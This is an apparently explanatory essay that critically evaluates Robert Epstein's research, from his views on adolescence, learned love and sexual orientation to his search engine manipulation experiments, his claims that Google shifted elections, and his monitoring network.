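In *The Case Against Adolescence* (2007), which he revised as *Teen 2.0* in 2010, Epstein argues that modern societies create most teenage turmoil. Before industrialization, he says, young people worked alongside adults and gradually became adults themselves. Schooling and age-based laws then cut them off from adults and left them to learn from one another. He wants young people to get adult rights and responsibilities one at a time, as soon as they can show they are ready, whatever their age.

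His best evidence comes from a survey of 186 preindustrial societies that the anthropologist Alice Schlegel and the psychologist Herbert Barry published in 1991. Epstein emphasizes that most of these societies had no word for adolescence and that in more than half, young males showed no antisocial behavior. If hormones or an unfinished brain made teenage turmoil inevitable, it should have appeared in all of them.

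But Schlegel and Barry concluded that nearly all societies recognize a stage between childhood and adulthood, even if they have no name for it. This counts against Epstein's claim that adolescence is a modern invention, but not his claim that it can be peaceful.

Other evidence suggests a pattern in development that doesn't depend much on culture. In 2018 Laurence Steinberg and colleagues reported testing more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Thrill-seeking peaked at about 19, while self-control kept improving into the mid-twenties. Epstein could reply that all 11 countries have schools and age limits. Still, the simplest reading is that teenagers almost everywhere are more inclined to take risks, and that their surroundings largely determine how much trouble this causes.

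Robert Epstein's website quotes a *Library Journal* review that called *Teen 2.0* the most comprehensive and authoritative book of its kind, and notes that the US Supreme Court cited the book in *Graham v. Florida* (2010). In that case, the Court banned life sentences without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, partly because it considered juveniles less mature than adults. That is close to the opposite of Epstein's view, so the citation is not an endorsement.

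### Learning to love

Epstein also argues that people can learn to love each other on purpose. While editing *Psychology Today*, he proposed that couples sign a "love contract" committing them to try, and he offered himself as a subject. Later, he gave UCSD students extra credit for doing exercises meant to build affection.

Arranged marriages are his main evidence, because many of these couples barely know each other at the wedding. In 2013 Epstein, Mansi Pandit and Mansi Thakar published "How Love Emerges in Arranged Marriages," which reported two small studies of people from several countries. Participants said their love had grown over the years, and they credited much of this to things a couple can control, especially commitment.

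These studies show that love can grow after a wedding, but they are weak evidence of how often it does or why. Unhappy couples are less likely to volunteer for such interviews, and people in a good marriage may misremember how they felt at the start. A 2012 comparison by Pamela Regan and colleagues helps a little. They questioned 58 Indian Americans and found about as much love in arranged marriages as in marriages of choice. So couples can apparently come to love each other without romance at the start, although none of these studies tested whether deliberate effort helps.

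The exercises are harder to defend. In Science-Based Medicine's *Scientific American Mind Is Not So Scientific*, the retired physician Harriet Hall objects to several that Epstein recommended to readers in 2009. In one, partners try to send each other a thought without speaking, and in another they hold their palms close together to feel "eerie kinds of sparks." She calls this pseudoscience. Partners might well feel closer afterward, since experiments have found that structured conversation brings strangers closer, but explaining that doesn't require auras or thought transfer. Feeling closer for an evening also wouldn't show that the exercises help a marriage last.

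### The online tests

Since the 1990s Epstein has put free psychological tests on the internet. They cover topics including mental health, parenting, stress, love and "adultness," and according to his website, more than a million people a year take them. Epstein collects data from the tests, which give visitors a score.

Hall mainly objected that Epstein hadn't shown that the tests measured what he said they did. He had defended his mental health test by reporting that scores predicted several things, including whether people had jobs, how successful they felt and whether they had been in therapy. But all of this information came from the same people answering questions on the same website. Hall said he should have given the test to people with known mental illnesses and to people known to be healthy, and checked whether it could tell them apart. When she took the test herself and ticked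 every odd-numbered symptom, it rated her as fairly healthy, with a possible eating disorder.

She was just as unimpressed by his 2011 article on stress, which drew on 3,304 test takers. Epstein reported that preventing stress helped more than relaxing afterward, and that the average score of 55.3 out of 100 would be an F at school. The F is meaningless because he wrote the questions and could have made them easier. The prevention result is more interesting, but it is only a correlation. Planning their days may make people calmer, or calm people may find it easier to plan.

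Hall also wrote that Epstein's questionnaire studies never appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but Epstein's CV now lists several that have. They include a 2024 study of stress management in *Scientific Reports* and a 2025 paper proposing "extended childhood disorder" as a diagnosis for troubled teenagers. Peer review does not solve the problem of who takes the tests, though, and this problem matters most for his work on sexual orientation.

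### Is everyone a mix of straight and gay?

In *Do Gays Have a Choice?*, Epstein (2006) argues that sexual orientation is a continuum, as the biologist Alfred Kinsey said in the 1940s. In his view, genes give each person a place or a range on it, and social pressure pushes those in the middle toward the straight end. He compares this to handedness. Genes explain only about a third of the variation in which hand people use, yet more than 90 percent are right-handed, because children learn to favor the right hand.

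The article took a middle position on therapy. Epstein said there was no legitimate evidence that bad parenting makes people gay, and that the word "reparative" implies gay people are broken. But he also wrote that some gay people clearly can change, though most of them probably can't. He based this largely on a 2003 study by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had interviewed 200 people who said they had lived as heterosexuals for at least five years. Spitzer had looked only for people who reported success, and he could not verify their accounts. Psychiatric News' *Times Calls Reparative Therapy "Pseudopsychiatry"* (2012) noted that he renounced the study that year, and Washington Blade's *Doctor's apology is better late than never* (2012) described his apology to gay people.

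The 2006 article included a hypothetical curve of how orientation is distributed and a quiz that Epstein had designed to produce a similar one, so a smooth curve from that quiz would have proved very little. He later collected data with a longer questionnaire. Epstein, Wang and Zankich (2023), in *Is everyone a mix of straight and gay?*, analyzed answers from 1,150,938 people in 215 countries and territories. Scores ranged from 0, for purely opposite-sex inclinations, to 18, for purely same-sex ones, and formed something close to a bell curve. Epstein and his coauthors took this as support for the idea that social pressure hides a widespread tendency toward bisexuality. They conceded that sampling bias had probably shaped the curve to some extent, but thought anonymous test takers might also be unusually honest.

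The bias could be very large. A random sample of 1.15 million people would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about a tenth of a point, but these people chose to take the test, and people who wonder about their orientation have more reason to do so. Suppose that 10 percent of a population feels some same-sex attraction and is five times as likely as everyone else to take the test. That group would make up about 36 percent of the test takers, whether a thousand people took the test or a million.

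Other surveys give a very different picture. Rahman, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of Sexual Orientation Across 28 Nations*, treat it as established that heterosexuality is considerably more common than bisexuality or homosexuality. Their data also came from internet volunteers, but from a general BBC survey. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, a review of how the International Classification of Diseases should treat sexual orientation, likewise concludes from surveys in several countries that the great majority of people identify as heterosexual.

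Epstein has a partial answer, because identity and attraction differ. Someone who calls himself straight may have had a same-sex fantasy, and Epstein's questionnaire would count it. His data show that many people report mixed attractions, and researchers can use them to study which answers tend to go together among people who take such tests. The data can't show what proportion of humanity has mixed attractions, or that social pressure keeps the rest from admitting to them.

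The answers may also depend on what people have just read. In *Exposure to continuous or fluid theories of sexual orientation*, Morandini, Dacosta and Dar-Nimrod (2021) gave heterosexual students summaries of evidence either that orientation is a continuum or that it is a set of separate categories. Moderates and progressives who read about the continuum then described themselves as less exclusively heterosexual. People who take Epstein's test after reading one of his articles may do the same.

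## Why did he turn to technology research, and how well has that work held up?

Epstein's interest in Google began with a dispute over his own website, which hosted some of his psychological tests. At the start of 2012, Google started warning searchers that the site might infect their computers. Nicole Perlroth of *The New York Times* reported that he wrote to Google's chief executive, his congressman and several newspapers, denying that anything was wrong and threatening legal action. Some weeks later he accepted that hackers had broken into the site, though he still blamed Google for damaging his name. He has since said he was struck that other companies' browsers blocked the site too, which they did because they relied on Google's list of dangerous sites.

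That September he published "Google: The case for hawkish regulation" in *The Kernel*, a British online magazine. AIBRT also lists an expanded version, "Why Google should be regulated," which ran in four parts in *The Huffington Post* that fall. His experiments on search results began in 2013, so he called for regulation before he had any data on how search results affect votes. Critics can reasonably suspect a grudge, but his motive has no bearing on whether the experiments are sound.

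Epstein's post at AIBRT is senior research psychologist. The institute, based in Vista, California, is a charity that raises money from the public.

### The search experiments

In 2015 Epstein and Ronald Robertson, also of AIBRT, published five experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They named their finding the search engine manipulation effect (SEME), the shift in opinions or voting preferences caused by search results ranked to favor one side. *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's 2023 written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reprints the paper.

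The first four experiments used the 2010 election for prime minister of Australia, because few Americans knew anything about the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. A session went like this:

1. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them, and said whom they would vote for.
2. They then had up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, an imitation of Google with 30 real search results spread over five pages.
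3. Everyone had access to the same 30 results. One randomly chosen group saw the pro-Gillard pages first, another saw the pro-Abbott pages first, and a control group saw an order that favored neither.
4. Participants rated the candidates again and said how they would vote now.

The main measure was vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in the number of people who favor the promoted candidate:

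VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of supporters before the search and x′ is the number afterward. If a group of 100 people goes from 50 supporters to 60, the VMP is 10/50, or 20 percent, but the shift is only 10 percentage points. VMP also makes the same shift look larger when fewer people support the candidate to begin with. In the same group, going from 10 supporters to 20 is also a 10-point shift, but the VMP is 100 percent.

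| Participants | Supporters of the favored candidate, before and after | VMP | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 people in San Diego | 31 to 46, out of 68 | 48.4% | 22 |
| 102 people in San Diego, bias slightly disguised | 30 to 49, out of 68 | 63.3% | 28 |
| 102 people in San Diego, bias better disguised | 30 to 41, out of 68 | 36.7% | 16 |
| 2,100 people online, from all 50 states | 701 to 961, out of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 |
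| 2,150 undecided voters in India | 728 to 805, out of 2,150 | 10.6% | 4 |

(The totals in the middle column leave out the control groups. The Indian experiment had no control group.)

The experimenters moved one result favoring the other candidate onto the first page to disguise the bias. In the third experiment, nobody showed any sign of noticing it. But the experimenters had asked only whether anything about the rankings "bothered" people, and they acknowledged that this question probably missed some who noticed.

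The Indian experiment was the most realistic. It took place during the 2014 parliamentary election, and participants already knew the three main candidates well. Rankings still had an effect, though a much smaller one than in the American experiments. Rahul Gandhi gained 29 supporters in the group whose search results favored him, gained one in another group, and lost 10 in the third.

Epstein and Robertson also reported a higher VMP for India, 19.8 percent, after excluding 56 people with "oppositional" responses. That figure is consistent with all 56 having supported the favored candidate before the search and abandoned him afterward. Excluding them reduces the number of his supporters before the search from 728 to 672 and leaves the number afterward at 805. Epstein and Robertson argued that a search company could avoid showing biased results to voters likely to react against them. But they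 had identified these people by their responses, which no company could know in advance.

Epstein often says that SEME can shift preferences by up to 80 percent in some groups. That figure is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. The published margin of error implies that only about 20 of them supported the candidate favored by the search rankings at the start. The experimenters compared many such groups, and the highest figure among many small groups is likely to be too high by chance.

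### How much could this change an election?

For a two-candidate race, Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

W is the margin, i is the proportion of voters with internet access, and u is the proportion of those voters who are undecided. In their example, 80 percent of voters are online, 10 percent of those are undecided, and the VMP is 25 percent, so W is 2 percent. The undecided voters online make up 8 percent of the electorate. If they start out evenly split, 4 percent of the electorate favors the promoted candidate, and a 25 percent increase adds one point. The other candidate loses that point, so the margin moves by two points.

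With India's VMP of 10.6 percent, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.8 points. That would still be enough to decide some elections, including Gillard and Abbott's. But the formula assumes all the undecided voters online see the biased results, nothing else counteracts them, and the effect lasts until people vote. The experiments measured opinions only right after the search, and Epstein and Robertson said they could not rule out a temporary effect.

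### Later studies

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), Epstein and Li repeated the procedure with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinions on the topic they were given. The VMP-style increases were 25.0 percent on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9 percent on fracking, and 17.8 percent on whether people are born gay or choose to be. These are shifts of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The researchers did not disguise the bias this time, and between 29 and 50 percent of people in the biased groups noticed it. The data were eight years old when the paper appeared.

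Epstein argues that search rankings could have a lasting influence because real users see biased results many times. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) had undecided American voters search up to three times for information about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. VMP rose from 14.3 percent after the first search to 20.2 percent after the second and 22.6 percent after the third. The search data came from two days in May 2016, and the researchers had not registered their methods in advance. Repetition clearly increased the effect, but the searches took place in one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would last for weeks. The VMP after one search was also close to the Indian figure, which suggests that rankings have much less influence on voters who know the candidates.

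Direct answers had larger effects. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested 1,736 Americans, again on Gillard and Abbott. Some saw a box above the search results with a short answer, and others put questions to an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. A single spoken answer produced a VMP of 43.8 percent, and six answers with the same bias produced 65.8 percent, although about 41 percent of people then suspected bias. The answers were blunt; one box began, "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." The study therefore shows how easily an open endorsement can sway people who know almost nothing about an election, but it is weaker evidence of the effect of the milder bias they might meet in practice.

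Epstein has named similar effects from search suggestions, targeted messages, the order of videos, quizzes that match people with candidates, personalized content, and bias repeated across several platforms.

He explains the size of SEME with operant conditioning, which he had studied with Skinner. About 86 percent of searches are for simple facts, according to an estimate he and Li cite, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. Searching therefore rewards people for trusting the top result, and they still trust it when they ask which candidate is better. Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich set out this explanation in the journal *Behavior and Social Issues* in 2024. In one test, the experimenters put the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list, and biased political results then had less influence, which fits the theory. But people who have learned to look further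 down a list will also find more pages favoring the other candidate, so the result doesn't show that trust alone made the difference.

### Have other researchers found the same thing?

Epstein and Li write that researchers have fully or partially replicated SEME multiple times, and they cite 15 works, eight of them Epstein's own. Some of the others are not really replications. Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos, for example, examined which news outlets Google featured but didn't test whether this changed anyone's opinions.

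The best outside support on the list comes from Frances Pogacar and colleagues, who studied beliefs about medical treatments in 2017. People who saw search results biased toward incorrect information made more mistakes than people who hadn't searched at all. But Pogacar's team changed the mix of pages, whereas Epstein says their order is enough.

Tim Draws and colleagues tested the effect of result order directly in a preregistered experiment in 2021. They showed people with mild opinions on five debated topics a balanced set of search results, ranked with varying degrees of bias. The order made no difference to how much people's opinions changed. Further analysis suggested that people moved toward whichever view was more common among the pages they looked at. Epstein and Li count this study among the replications too.

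The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kadoodle spread its results over five pages and people spent most of their time on the first, where nearly everything favored one side. They could have read the opposing pages but mostly didn't. So it is fairly well established that one-sided search results can move weakly held opinions, but less clear that people trust a page more just because it is at the top.

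Epstein also worked on reducing the effect. A 2017 paper reported a VMP of 39.0 percent in a new replication. This fell to 22.1 percent with a warning that the rankings were biased and to 13.8 percent with a more detailed warning. Only alternating the results between candidates eliminated the effect.

The authorship of that paper is in dispute. The publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, lists Epstein, Robertson, and two professors at Northeastern University, David Lazer and Christo Wilson. AIBRT leaves out Lazer and Wilson on its website, and says that the research was finished in mid-2015, more than a year before either man knew about it, and that Epstein has asked the publisher to withdraw the article. The published author list supports Lazer and Wilson's authorship, but they don't seem to have answered the complaint in public. The dispute may depend on whether later work on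 the analysis or manuscript counts as a contribution to the original research.

### Did Google shift votes in 2016?

Epstein's claims about real elections go much further than his experiments. In 2015 he and Robertson noted that nearly a quarter of national elections are won by margins under 3 percent, and wrote that SEME "could conceivably" affect many elections. A few years later, in a chapter published by ProMarket, he wrote that Google had "likely been determining the outcomes" of upwards of 25 percent of the world's national elections. The later figure appears to be based on the earlier one, with a possibility restated as a likelihood. Biased search results might change a close election, but someone still has to show that the results were biased and that they changed the outcome.

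For the 2016 US presidential election, AIBRT recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, in 24 states and saved more than 13,000 of their election-related searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Raters then scored the pages that the results linked to. Epstein reported that Google's results favored Clinton in all ten positions on the first page, in both Democratic and Republican states. He combined this bias with the effects from his experiments to estimate how many votes it had shifted.

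On July 16, 2019, Epstein told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz that Google's results had probably given Clinton at least 2.6 million votes, and that he had supported her himself. In December 2023 he testified with more certainty that Google had shifted the votes "using subliminal techniques." This contradicts his 2015 paper, which pointed out that search results are easy to see and that people miss only the pattern in their order.

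The estimate has several weak points. Almost every large American newspaper that made an endorsement had backed Clinton, so a search engine that ranked popular news sites highly would probably have produced results that favored her. Undecided voters had also been hearing about both candidates for more than a year. And the researchers never measured whether the search results changed how anyone voted.

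Google has consistently denied the claim. In 2015 its head of search, Amit Singhal, wrote in *Politico* that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate users. Panagiotis Metaxas, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, said that Epstein had shown what influence Google could have had if it had manipulated its results. He added that he and others who had audited search results for years "know that this did not happen." Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA agreed that the general issue was extremely important but questioned how many undecided voters use Google to choose a candidate.

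Robertson, Epstein's former coauthor, led one of the independent audits with Lazer and Wilson. After Trump's inauguration, they collected search results from the computers of 187 people and scored each website by whether Democrats or Republicans tended to share it. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ranking moved the average slightly to the right. *The Economist* ran its own test in 2019 and found that Google favored reputable outlets and showed no sign of favoring the left. Neither audit covers the weeks before the 2016 election, so they can't directly refute Epstein's data, but they do make it less likely that Google had a deliberate policy of helping Democrats.

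Epstein has two main replies. The first is that intent doesn't matter, because even an algorithm nobody has tampered with will favor one side and shift votes. This is a good point, and easier to defend than his accusations against Google. The second is a response to critics who say other influences would outweigh search bias. Epstein and colleagues argue that single-search experiments may underestimate the effect. That is possible, but the experiments also leave out advertising, news coverage and conversation, which could make it smaller.

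He also relies on leaked material. In his 2023 testimony, he said a video of a Google staff meeting after the 2016 election showed the company's leaders promising to prevent another Trump victory with their "great strength and resources and reach." The video shows executives upset by the result, but the finance chief, Ruth Porat, used those words when talking about advancing the company's values and didn't mention defeating Trump.

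### Monitoring the technology companies

Since 2016 Epstein has been building a network to record what technology companies show people. Volunteers let AIBRT's software save search results, suggestions, video recommendations and other content that normally disappears. He compares this to the way Nielsen measures television audiences. The approach makes sense, because companies personalize what they show and outsiders can't otherwise see it.

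The network grew from 2,742 voters in 10 swing states in 2022 to more than 14,500 registered voters in all 50 states by May 2024, when Epstein testified to a Texas Senate committee (Epstein, 2024, *America's Digital Shield*). By then it had saved over 90 million items. He said that $4 million in donations had paid for it so far and that making it permanent would cost $50 million. He also proposed requiring Google to share its index, the database behind its search results, so that other companies could build search engines on it.

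He told the Texas senators that Google had flipped hundreds of elections, including the 2020 presidential election. His current evidence included a finding that Google was sending Democrats reminders to register to vote at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. The difference in rates alone doesn't show that Google was choosing recipients by party, which would be serious. Democrats and Republicans in the panel may also differ in age, location, or how often they visit Google's home page, and any of these could explain the difference.

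Epstein says monitoring has already changed Google's behavior. His main example is a letter that Cruz and two other senators sent to Google's chief executive on November 5, 2020, after seeing his data. In his account, Google stopped its bias and its partisan voting reminders that day. But the presidential election was two days earlier, so reminders to vote would have ended anyway. Epstein points out that Georgia still had Senate runoffs to come, which gave Google a reason to continue the reminders there, but this doesn't show that the letter caused the change.

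Before the 2024 election, he warned that Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes if nobody monitored it. Trump won, and in 2025 Epstein and colleagues presented a conference paper on 24.8 million items saved during the campaign. They wrote in its title that monitoring "appears to have reduced" political bias. This is hard to test without a comparison between monitored and unmonitored users. A Democratic win could have counted as evidence of manipulation, and a Republican win as evidence that monitoring had stopped it.

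In January 2025 he testified in Texas again, this time about harmful content that companies send to children and teenagers. The network had begun recording what more than 2,600 young people saw. He describes himself as leaning left, but his political audience is now largely conservative. In 2019 he told the *Los Angeles Times* that the embrace from conservatives was "driving me crazy." He has published his experiments in scientific journals, but has presented the monitoring results mainly in testimony, conference talks and opinion articles. To check his claims about actual elections, other researchers would need the underlying data and details of how AIBRT recruits its volunteers and rates the pages they see.
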